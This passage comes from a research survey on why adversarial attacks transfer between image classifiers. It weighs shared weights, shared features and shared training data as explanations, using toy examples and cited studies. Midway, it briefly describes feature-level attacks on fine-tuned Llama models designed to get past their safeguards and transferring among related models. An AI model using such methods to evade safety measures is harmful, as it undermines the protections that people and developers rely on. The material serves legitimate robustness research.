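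The other experiment tested the paper's proposed defence, also called ReMoS. It runs the new task's images through the pre-trained network and counts how often each neuron is active. Each weight then gets a score that is higher if the neurons it connects are often active and lower if the weight is large. ReMoS sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and fine-tunes the network as usual. The weights it sets to zero are therefore mostly large ones that the new task rarely uses.

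ReMoS kept most of the pre-trained weights but cut the error rate on malicious inputs by about three quarters on average, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Which weights change therefore appears to matter more than how many. Zhang and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves many flaws in place because the new data set is small and mostly unrelated to them. This is closer to the initialisation version, in which the network inherits something that training fails to remove. But resetting large weights also changes how the network responds to altered images, so the result also fits a feature-based explanation.

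### An attack aimed at one neuron

A more basic problem with comparing fine-tuned and retrained networks is that the attack itself is better suited to networks with inherited neurons. Suppose that the first penultimate-layer neuron in the pre-trained network responds to fine diagonal stripes. The attack then adds whatever stripes raise that neuron's activation most. A fine-tuned network inherits the neuron, with the same connections and similar weights. If the inherited neuron still responds to stripes, its activation will rise sharply, and so will the score of the class with the largest weight on it.

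A retrained network also has a first neuron in its penultimate layer, but that neuron might respond to fur, or to nothing recognisable. If the network had a stripe detector elsewhere, the numbering would not matter, because the output layer would respond to that neuron instead. But the network starts from random weights and trains on different data, so it may not develop a single stripe detector. It might spread its response to stripes over dozens of neurons, none of which changes much.

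Ordinary attacks target the correct class and tend to weaken the evidence for it. Any accurate network must use some of that evidence, so these attacks can transfer even between networks that don't share starting weights, as Szegedy and colleagues found with digit classifiers. The success rates of 3% to 7% against retrained networks therefore show only that those networks resist this attack, and may understate how well another attack from the same pre-trained network would work.

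Chin and colleagues also used the first neuron every time, whereas the original attack works through the neurons one after another. The choice matters because different neurons tend to trigger different classes. When Rezaei and Liu attacked a face recogniser, they needed about 48 crafted inputs on average to trigger every person at least once with five people, and 413 with twenty. A success rate based on a single neuron therefore depends partly on how the new output layer uses that neuron. After fine-tuning on Flowers, the first neuron may have had little effect on the output, while some of the other 511 neurons in ResNet-18's penultimate layer might have given a success rate far above 14%. Repeating the experiment with every neuron would show how much of the variation between data sets comes from the choice of neuron.

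Zhang and colleagues tried a second family of attacks, which activate many neurons throughout the pre-trained network. These attacks were less successful against fine-tuned networks, with an average error rate of about 52%, compared with about 76% for the penultimate-layer attack. The researchers suggest that later layers partly correct a disturbance in the middle layers, whereas a disturbance in the penultimate layer goes straight to the output. The broader attacks depend less on any single neuron, but they still target the pre-trained network's neurons and do not account for its errors, so they would not give retrained networks a fair test either.

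### The size of the changes

The cap of 0.4 that Chin and colleagues used is also unusually high. Researchers often use a cap of 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) for colour photographs, and the attack library Torchattacks sets the same default for one of its attacks. The 0.4 cap is nearly 13 times as large.

Each of the attack's 40 rounds shifts a pixel by 0.01, so a pixel that starts at its clean value reaches the cap of 0.4 only if every round pushes it in the same direction. Many pixels probably end up well short. Under a cap of 8/255, by contrast, a pixel pushed steadily in one direction would have to stop during the fourth round.

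Even with such a high cap, the retrained networks classified at least 93% of the altered images correctly, counting only images they had classified correctly when clean. The objects must therefore have remained recognisable, at least to a network that had learned to recognise them independently. Distortion alone could explain the fine-tuned networks' failures only if those networks were much more sensitive to distortion in general.

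The high cap makes it harder to tell from the success rates how much distance matters. On Dogs, every method that started from the pre-trained weights had a success rate of at least 89%, which leaves little room for differences between them. According to the margin argument, a weaker attack would stop working after a smaller change in the weights. Under a cap of 8/255, success against the fully fine-tuned Dogs network might drop steeply while linear probes remained vulnerable, or the attack might fail on both. The relationship between distance and success could therefore be quite different when the changes are too small for a person to notice.

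Chin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning every layer does not reliably protect a network from an attack made on the public pre-trained network it started from, and that retraining from scratch almost completely defeats this particular attack. Their comparison with L2-SP also makes it likely that staying closer to the pre-trained network helps the attack, at least on some tasks. They did not show that this is due to closeness in weights rather than in features, since they measured both distances and wrote of similarity in general. They also trained networks that started from random weights but learned to copy the pre-trained network's features, which is a more direct way to separate the two effects.

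## The view that shared features matter, not shared weights

A network's weights affect its output only through the features they produce. If two networks compute the same features for an altered image, and their output layers use those features in the same way, an attack that fools one also fools the other, even if their weights have nothing in common. According to this view, starting from the same weights is only one way to get similar features, and attack success falls as weight distance grows only because changing the weights usually changes the features too. That would help explain why attacks succeeded more often against DELTA than against L2-SP, and why pruning most of a network's weights hardly weakened the attacks.

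The view risks being true by definition, since attack transfer means that a second network also responds wrongly to the altered image. It explains transfer only if the similarity between the networks can be measured without running the attack. Feature distance is the obvious measure, but it can mislead in much the same way as weight distance.

### Distant weights, identical behaviour

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single output, which is the margin. The first neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The second has incoming weights of −1 and 3 and an outgoing weight of −2. Both neurons set negative values to zero. The clean input (1, 0.5) produces the features 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the margin is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the network classifies the input correctly. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 changes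 it to (0.9, 0.6). The features become 1.2 and 0.9, and the margin drops to 1.2 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.6, so the network misclassifies the input.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the output the same for every possible input but changes all six weights. The distance between the old and new weight vectors is √68, or about 8.2. Each vector is about 4.5 long, so they are nearly as far apart as two vectors of that length can be.

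Another way to change the weights without changing the output is to multiply all the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10. Each feature becomes ten times larger but is weighted a tenth as much, and the weight distance is now 34.9.

A much smaller change can defeat the attack. Lowering the second neuron's weight from 3 to 2.4, a weight distance of just 0.6, raises the margin on the altered input to 1.2 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.12, so the network classifies it correctly.

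| Network | Weight distance | Feature distance on altered input | Margin on clean input | Margin on altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Neurons swapped | 8.2 | 0.42 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Weights rescaled | 34.9 | 13.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| One weight lowered | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 0.12 |

The attack works on the two distant networks and fails on the close one. A large weight distance is therefore no evidence that an attack will fail. This is consistent with the margin bound, which guarantees transfer only below a threshold distance. A large feature distance isn't evidence of failure either, since it is largest for the rescaled network, which the attack fools as easily as the original.

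Swapping and rescaling are symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and several others, and points out that a large network inherits the symmetries of its parts. The examples therefore carry over to neighbouring layers of a deep network. Researchers met the same problem when judging networks by how flat the loss is around their weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that changing how the weights describe a function can make the same solution look flat or sharp. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that correcting for scale isn't enough, because rescaling is only one way to describe the same function with different weights.

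More sophisticated comparisons of features can also fail. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, measured how similar each network's features were for every pair of inputs, then compared these similarity patterns between networks. The order of the neurons doesn't affect this comparison. They found networks with exactly the same function whose patterns were almost uncorrelated, and networks with different functions whose patterns were highly correlated. Adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero can produce such a mismatch, because these neurons don't affect the output but can dominate the comparison if their activations are large.

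Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity, because each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, which pushes networks towards this version but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

### Why fine-tuning seldom follows a symmetry

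Defenders of the weight-similarity explanation can reply that nobody fine-tunes a network by swapping its neurons. The relevant test is whether weight distance helps predict if attacks will transfer between networks trained from the same starting weights.

Theory partly supports this reply. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that in idealised training, with infinitely small steps, the weights always move at right angles to the directions in which a continuous symmetry, such as rescaling, would take them. In two-layer networks like the one above, this means that the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. For the first neuron in the example, this difference is 5 − 1 = 4. Rescaling changes it to 500 − 0.01 = 499.99, so idealised training could never turn the original network into the rescaled one.

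Real training takes larger steps, which can break these conservation laws, as *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) describes. Batch normalisation, which is standard in networks like ResNet-18, creates a more practical exception. It rescales each neuron's values to a standard spread, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by any positive number doesn't change the output. The ordinary penalty on large weights shrinks those weights towards zero, which is one such rescaling. Some of the weight distance that fine-tuning creates in these networks may therefore not affect what they do.

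Swapping neurons is harder to do in small steps, and averaging two networks' weights can reveal it. In the toy example, averaging the original network with its swapped twin gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights of 0.5 and 1 and an outgoing weight of −0.5. The averaged network has a margin of −1 on the clean input, so it misclassifies an input that both the original and its twin classify correctly. Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no such drop in performance between networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, although large-scale swapping would probably have caused one.

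Neyshabur and colleagues also found that networks fine-tuned from one source have similar features, at least in their early layers. On their 0-to-1 similarity score, two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays scored 0.82 after the first block of layers, while a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch scored 0.001. After the last block, the scores were 0.16 and 0.08.

Among networks fine-tuned from one source, weight distance probably reflects real changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether those changes affect a particular attack. Comparisons with retrained networks are less meaningful. A retrained network's neurons come in an arbitrary order, and part of its large distance from the pre-trained network comes only from that order, like the 8.2 in the toy example.

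### Attacks on inputs and attacks on features

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) worked out when two networks' features need to match for an attack on one to fool the other. They compared attacks that alter the input with attacks that add a change directly to the features inside the network.

Let φ(x) be a network's features for input x and w its output weights, so that its score is w · φ(x). Suppose a second network has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The matrices cancel, so both networks give every input the same score. An attack on one network therefore works equally well on the other.

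A change δ to the features, however, changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If w is (3, 4) and an input has the features (2, −1), the first network's score is 6 − 4 = 2. The most harmful feature change of length 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the score by 5. Rotating the features and output weights by 90 degrees gives the second network output weights of (−4, 3) and features of (1, 2). Its score is still 2, but the same feature change alters it by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With a rotation of 60 degrees, the change would lower the second network's score by 2.5, and with a rotation of 180 degrees, it would raise the score by 5.

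A random rotation almost always destroys the attack when there are many features. With H features, the share of the harm that carries over averages zero and has a typical size of about √(2/(πH)), which is 3.5% for the 512 penultimate-layer features of ResNet-18. The chance of an effect at least a fifth as large as the original, in either direction, is then less than 1 in 10,000. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues present this as a simplified model.

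The test used ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. Each attack was a single change, applied to 20 images from one class, meant to make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. The change was added either to the images themselves or to their features at one of four layers, and was computed using one, three, five or seven of the networks at once.

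Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Changes to the features worked on the networks they were made for but rarely on others, except at the first layer tested, where they sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because early features differ less between networks. Neither using more networks nor allowing larger changes appeared to affect how well they transferred, although larger changes made the attacks stronger on the networks used to create them.

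The ten networks did not share starting weights, so the result confirms that attacks on inputs can transfer without shared starting weights. But they did share training data, architecture and classes, which a pre-trained network and a transferred one often don't. The changes to the inputs were also large: if pixels run from 0 to 1, even the smallest cap of 0.25 is about eight times the common cap of 8/255.

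Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama language model with about 3 billion weights on three data sets and saved copies during training, giving 13 models including the original. Attacks on the features, which were meant to get past the models' safeguards, consistently transferred among these 13 models, often with no loss of success, but rarely between independently developed models.

Feature alignment differed just as sharply. Cosine similarity is 1 when two models' features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for independent models. The fine-tuned models were also close in origin and had trained for at most 800 steps, so this result fits the weight-similarity explanation equally well. The attacks' success also varied a lot between random seeds.

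Whether features must align depends on what the attack targets. An attack that acts directly on features needs them to line up almost exactly. The attack by Chin and colleagues aims at a feature of the pre-trained network but changes only the image. If a fine-tuned network's features were rotated and its output layer rotated to match, the altered image would fool it just as often. But if fine-tuning had removed the response that the attack exploits, the attack would fail, however similar the other features were. An ordinary PGD attack on the correct class depends even less on matching individual neurons, but it needs the two networks to rely on some of the same evidence in the image.

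Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that sharing a component can also help input attacks transfer. They made text attacks on pairs of models that handle both images and text, then tried the attacks on 14 other models. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, and seemed higher when the models shared an underlying language model. Sharing an image-processing component made little or no apparent difference.

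### Comparing input gradients

If transfer depends on how two networks respond to altered inputs, it makes sense to compare those responses directly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) does so by comparing input gradients.

Let s be the input gradient of the source network, on which the attacker works, and t that of the target. For a small change to the input, the target's error rises by roughly the change multiplied by t, entry by entry and added up. An attacker whose change may have a Euclidean length of at most ε does best on the source by moving a distance of ε along s. The target's error then rises by about

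ε × ‖t‖ × R, where R = (s · t) / (‖s‖ × ‖t‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. To this approximation, a transferred attack does R times as much harm as one made on the target itself, so it does 30% as much if R is 0.3 and none if R is zero or below. For attacks that cap the change to each pixel separately, the formula changes slightly but the idea is the same.

This measure handles the toy networks better than either distance does. Swapping or rescaling the neurons leaves the function unchanged, so the input gradients stay the same and R is exactly 1. But R is 0.996 for the network with one lowered weight, even though the attack fails on it. The attack lowers that network's margin by 0.98, almost as much as the 1.1 drop in the original network, but fails because the clean margin has risen from 0.5 to 1.1. R measures how much of an attack's effect carries over, but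 not whether that effect is large enough to cause a mistake.

Demontis and colleagues tested gradient alignment, R, on classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. They used six types of classifier, including neural networks and simpler methods, and trained the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images. When a source and target had better-aligned gradients, the attacks made on each were more similar, and the source's attack came closer to causing as much error in the target as an attack made on the target itself. Both correlations were statistically significant, and tests on Android malware detection supported the main findings.

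Shared weights can't explain the alignment, because the sources and targets had different training images and were often different types of classifier. Gradients don't fully explain why the attacks transfer either. Random forests, which classify by combining many yes-or-no rules, have no useful input gradient, yet attacks made on other classifiers easily fooled them on the digit images.

The evidence for the gradient theory is also old and comes from fairly simple tasks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reviews how researchers tested ten theories of attack transfer, and lists handwritten digits as the largest image data set used to test the gradient theory. The paper's own experiments used ImageNet and networks trained to resist attacks. Using a resistant network as the source raised the success rate against resistant targets by an average of 6.5 percentage points. This fits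 the idea that attacks transfer better between networks that respond alike, but it doesn't test gradient alignment.

Either shared features or shared weights could produce gradient alignment, so finding it doesn't show which one explains the transfer. In lazy training, for example, two networks can have nearly parallel input gradients because neither has moved far from the same starting weights. The formula also needs adjusting for the attack by Chin and colleagues, which follows the gradient of one neuron's activation instead of the error. For that attack, the relevant angle is between the resulting change to the image and the transferred network's input gradient. With a cap of 0.4, the change may also be too large for any calculation based on the gradient at the clean image to be accurate.

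### Sensitivities inherited from ImageNet

A more specific version of the feature view concerns non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. These features are patterns in images, not neuron activations, though a network can use one only if some of its activations respond to it. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) argues that transferred networks inherit their reliance on these patterns from pre-training.

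The first attacks on each network used its own weights, so they measure vulnerability but not attack transfer. The table gives the percentage drop in accuracy for ResNet-18 under a ten-step PGD attack. This drop equals the attack success rate if the attack never turns a wrong prediction into a correct one.

| Data set | Retrained from scratch | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
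| Pets | 34% | 83% | 96% |
| Flowers | 9% | 70% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Alphabet | under 1% | 97% | 100% |

Alphabet is an artificial data set of images of the 26 letters with random noise added. Retrained and fully fine-tuned networks both classified almost all of its clean images correctly, so higher clean accuracy can't explain why the fine-tuned network was so much more vulnerable. Pre-training must have introduced or preserved a sensitivity that training on the letters alone would not have produced.

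Zhang and colleagues tested this sensitivity with universal perturbations, single fixed patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. The pattern that fooled the fine-tuned Alphabet network looked like noise, while the one for the retrained network contained visible parts of the target letter. They then tried the fine-tuned network's pattern on versions of that network saved earlier in training. It already worked very well on versions from near the start, which suggests that the network inherited the weakness rather than learning it from the letters.

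In the experiment closest to attack transfer, patterns made on the pre-trained network clearly reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned networks on the other data sets but barely affected retrained ones. Unlike the attack by Chin and colleagues, these patterns did not target one particular neuron, so the choice of neuron alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A pattern made for a network with ImageNet's classes could still suit fine-tuned networks better for other reasons, since those networks retain much of how the pre-trained network processes images.

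These results are good evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit specific weaknesses. They don't show that similar features matter more than similar weights, because the fine-tuned networks inherited both features and weights, while the retrained ones inherited neither. The results fit the initialisation version of the weight-similarity explanation particularly well, since it also predicts that training leaves some inherited properties in place.

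Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks tended to be more vulnerable the less their new data set resembled ImageNet. This is harder for the distance version to explain, because a very different task might be expected to move the weights further and so remove more of the inherited weaknesses. However, the study did not compare weight distances, and this result concerns attacks made using the fine-tuned networks themselves. Attacks made using the pre-trained network could still become less successful as the tasks diverge.

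### Predicting attack transfer from feature similarity

If similar features cause attacks to transfer, a good measure of feature similarity should predict which attacks succeed. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Neyshabur and colleagues used. It takes the similarity between a network's features for every pair of images, and measures how well these similarities agree with those from a second network. CKA ignores the order, rotation and overall scale of the features, so it avoids both problems in the toy example.

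Because CKA ignores rotation, it is a poor predictor of whether attacks that act directly on features will transfer. Some of the independently developed language models in the study by Gupta and colleagues had CKA scores as high as 0.99 with each other, even though attacks on their features rarely transferred. Ignoring rotation should be an advantage when predicting the transfer of attacks on inputs.

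In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used CKA to measure the similarity of 20 image classifiers and found no consistent correlation between similarity and attack transfer across a range of attacks. The most similar pair, the small networks SqueezeNet and MNASNet, scored 0.57, yet for some attacks their transfer success rate was among the lowest. A few families of networks showed hints of a correlation, but these disappeared on closer inspection.

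They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. Among attacks that try to produce a particular wrong class, the tree predicted the success of two kinds very well. It came within one percentage point 96% of the time for black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs, and 91% of the time for Carlini and Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools a network.

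The corresponding figure was only 3% for attacks that use the network's weights, and 4% for PGD and its one-step version, FGSM. On all of these, the tree's errors were larger than those from always predicting the average success rate. The prediction therefore failed on PGD, the type of attack most relevant to an attacker who holds a public pre-trained network.

The tree's successes are also less impressive than they look. Average success rates for the black-box and Carlini and Wagner attacks were between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about three points, so there was little variation to predict. Low variation can't fully explain the tree's accuracy, because across all the attacks whose success varied little, its predictions were within one point only 35% of the time. The number of layers may also have let the tree identify individual networks and learn how vulnerable each one usually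 was, with little use of similarity. Klause and Bunzel inspected the tree and could not find a pattern that explained its accuracy.

This result is a problem for predicting attack transfer from a single feature score, but it is only weak evidence against the feature view itself. CKA scores across the 20 networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The networks also had different architectures, so no two shared starting weights. A better test would compare many networks fine-tuned from one source and measure how similarly they respond to both altered and clean images.

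## The view that attacks come from shared training data

Two networks can have similar features because their weights are similar or because they trained on similar data. If they trained on much the same images, they may have learned the same fragile patterns, even from unrelated starting weights. An attack that reverses those patterns should then fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view.

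Their argument rests on non-robust features. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average over the images x. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but the attacker can push its average below zero.

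For example, suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values in a small photograph is 0.01 above normal on average if the photograph shows a cat and 0.01 below if it shows a dog. If each value also varies randomly by about 0.2, a single pixel is almost useless for identifying the class. But if the pixels vary independently, the random variation in their average is only about 0.0036, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the cat photographs by 0.02, their pixels are 0.01 below normal on average, and the sign gives the wrong class 99.7% of the time. Ordinary training minimises error on clean images, so it does not penalise a network for relying on this pattern, and the same small change would fool every network that does.

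### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real data contains such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little besides those patterns matched the labels. They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they then picked a new class, altered the image slightly until the classifier chose that class, and relabelled the image to match. A photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal images with the correct labels.

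In one version, they picked the new class at random, so what a person sees in the image is almost no guide to its label. In the other, the new class depended on the old one, so that every dog became a frog, for example. These are the accuracies on normal test images from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
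| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed labels gave lower accuracy than the random ones but are the more convincing test, because a network that had learned what dogs look like would label the dogs in the test set as frogs. To get 43.7% right, the trained network must have used the faint patterns that the attack had added. With random labels, the visible content can still correlate slightly with the labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small effect from this. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same method to five sets of medical images.

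The altered images contain more than the first classifier's quirks, because quirks unrelated to the data would not help a new network classify unaltered photographs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another reading of the result. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. An attacker can weakly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and their combined interference activates the target. On this account, training on relabelled images works because the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful on clean images. The weakness would then lie partly in how a network stores what it has learned. Two networks would share it only if their features overlapped in similar ways, which similar data might encourage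 but wouldn't guarantee. Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of overlap only in toy networks, and they note that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features explain why attacks transfer between architectures. They made the fixed-label training set with a ResNet-50, then trained five different architectures on it. If an architecture tends to learn the same fragile patterns as ResNet-50, it should do well on normal test images after this training, and ordinary networks with that architecture should be easy to fool with attacks made on ResNet-50. Ordinary networks were easier to fool if their architecture had done better on the test images. This is hard to explain by shared weights, since different architectures can't start from the same weights. But five architectures are a small sample, and some may learn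 better than others from any data.

### Weaknesses that belong to one set of weights

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every attack works this way. In a reply to their paper, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these examples, relabeled with the wrong classes the fooled network had assigned them, did not learn to classify normal images. The examples apparently exploited flaws in a single network rather than useful patterns in the data.

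To see how common such flaws are, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They attacked one, then measured how much each successful attack changed the average output of the other four. A score of 1 means the attack changed that average as much as swapping in a normal image of the other class would, and a score near zero means it barely changed the average.

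With a cap of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes therefore tended to exploit flaws in one network, while larger ones nearly always disturbed something that the networks had in common. But 0.10 is a low threshold, and a score above it doesn't mean that the attack fooled the other four networks.

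These results are compatible with the weight-similarity explanation. A flaw specific to one set of weights can't explain transfer between independently trained networks, but it could explain transfer to a fine-tuned network, which inherits those weights. It is less clear whether the flaw would survive fine-tuning. Crawford and colleagues took images attacked with a method designed not to transfer, and applied the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of the images went back to their original class, even in the network under attack, whereas ordinary PGD attacks kept their effect about 95% of the time. Since slightly altering the image usually undoes the non-transferring attacks, slightly changing the weights through fine-tuning might undo them too.

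Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested attack transfer on a larger scale. They trained one network as the source and 100 others as targets, all with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For photographs, they used the 19-layer network VGG-19 and made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They also ran the experiment on handwritten digits, with a smaller network and 1,000 images.

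On average, an adversarial example fooled 36% of the targets on CIFAR-10 and only 8% on the digits. If the data alone determined a network's weaknesses, nearly every attack should have fooled nearly every target. The type of attack probably lowered both figures, because it produces altered images very close to the point where the source network changes its answer, so k in the margin argument is near zero.

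Transfer varied widely with the image. For the digits, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among examples made from the same image, but 18 points among all examples. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 19 and 45 points. Some images were therefore much easier to attack than others across all the targets, which suggests that the data matters. An unusual or ambiguous image may have a small margin in every network, whatever the network's starting weights.

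The source network's starting weights also mattered. Katzir and Elovici trained a second source network and made a matching set of CIFAR-10 attacks. The two sources gave the same result in 80% of cases, but in many of these, neither source's attack fooled any target. When those cases were excluded, agreement fell to 27%. Excluding shared failures was bound to lower the figure, but the result still shows that two sources with the same training data are far from interchangeable.

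Katzir and Elovici argue that training barely adjusts a network's response in regions with little data, so the random starting weights determine the boundaries between classes there. Melamed and colleagues make a similar argument about unused directions. If this explanation is right, networks with the same starting weights should share more of these boundaries, though Katzir and Elovici did not test that.

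In their most surprising result, attacks made on the digit network fooled random forests 74% of the time, but fooled networks just like the source only 8% of the time. Transfer evidently also depends on how fragile the target is, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the source and target learned the same patterns.

### Alignment after a single training step

Networks can start to share weaknesses very early in training. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) gave two networks independent random weights and trained them to tell cats from dogs on different batches of CIFAR-10 images. After each training step, BenShmuel calculated the direction of an adversarial change for each network and measured the angle between the two directions, averaged over more than 100 test images.

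Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions. After one step, it was below 40 degrees, though both networks were still at the chance accuracy of 50%. One began to improve only at the third step and the other at the tenth. BenShmuel also found early alignment in convolutional networks and in networks trained on two ImageNet classes.

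The proposed explanation concerns the first layer, where the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Because images have a lot in common, these sums tend to point in related directions, even for different neurons in different networks. BenShmuel measured an average angle of about 74 to 76 degrees between the updates in two networks, whereas unrelated directions would average about 89. If the updates are large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, the adversarial directions follow the updates and become aligned too.

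The Adam training method makes this more likely because its first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. The learning rate in the cat-and-dog experiment was 0.01. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, a common scheme draws starting weights between −0.018 and 0.018, so a single step of 0.01 can erase much of the random start.

This evidence only partly supports the data view. It shows that adversarial directions can align without shared starting weights, but the networks had not yet learned any pattern that helped them classify images. BenShmuel treats the effect as separate from ordinary attack transfer and suggests it could occur even if the training images were random noise. The measurements also ignore sign, so an angle of 150 degrees counts as 30, even though an attack in the opposite direction would tend to make the second network more confident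 in the right answer.

Early alignment may have lasting effects. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell planes from cars, using a learning rate of 0.01 for one pair and 0.0001 for the other. The pairs reached similar accuracy, but the angles between their adversarial directions differed greatly. Both pairs used the same data, so the training settings must have caused the difference.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

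The data view also implies that adversarial training should make separately trained networks more likely to share whatever weaknesses remain. In adversarial training, developers attack a network as it trains and teach it to classify the altered images correctly, which discourages it from using patterns that a small change can reverse. Networks trained this way have fewer patterns to use, so they should be more likely to rely on the same ones.

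Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they made attacks on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 images and a cap of 16/255. They reported the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means that more attacks transferred:

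| Attack made on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary network | 48% | 33% |

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even without an attack. Those in the study classified between 50% and 72% of clean images correctly, so attacks don't cause all of their errors. But this can't explain the difference between 13% and 48%, because the targets were the same in both cases. Adversarially trained networks seem to share weaknesses that ordinary networks don't reveal.

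These need not be the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues meant. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of up to 2/255, then attacked them with changes eight times as large. A pattern that withstands the smaller changes may not withstand the larger ones. The paper's own explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely more on whole parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and less on fine texture.

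Researchers disagree about whether adversarially trained networks are also better sources for attacks on ordinary networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and Awad and colleagues found that they are, but Djilani and colleagues found that using them as sources makes such attacks less successful.

The size of the changes made to the images may account for some of this disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that allowing changes of up to 16/255 exaggerates attack transfer because changes that large can damage the image itself. At that limit, PGD attacks made on one adversarially trained network fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50. They therefore used a limit of 4/255 for their main tests and counted only images that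 every network classified correctly before the attack.

To compare networks, the researchers calculated each one's input gradient, marked its value at every pixel as positive, negative or too small to matter, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. The similarity was always positive among four adversarially trained networks with different architectures, but close to zero among four ordinary networks, which also had different architectures.

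The attacks followed the same pattern. PGD attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 always fooled that network but fooled the other three ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time. Attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, but direct attacks on those networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Averaged over all the pairs, a transferred attack was about 18% as successful as a direct one.

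The near-zero similarity is strong evidence against a strong form of the data view, which holds that learning the same task from similar images is enough to give networks the same weaknesses. A comparison between two ResNet-50 networks with the same classes, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, is also evidence against it. Attacks on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. The training method made a large difference even though the networks shared an architecture and classes.

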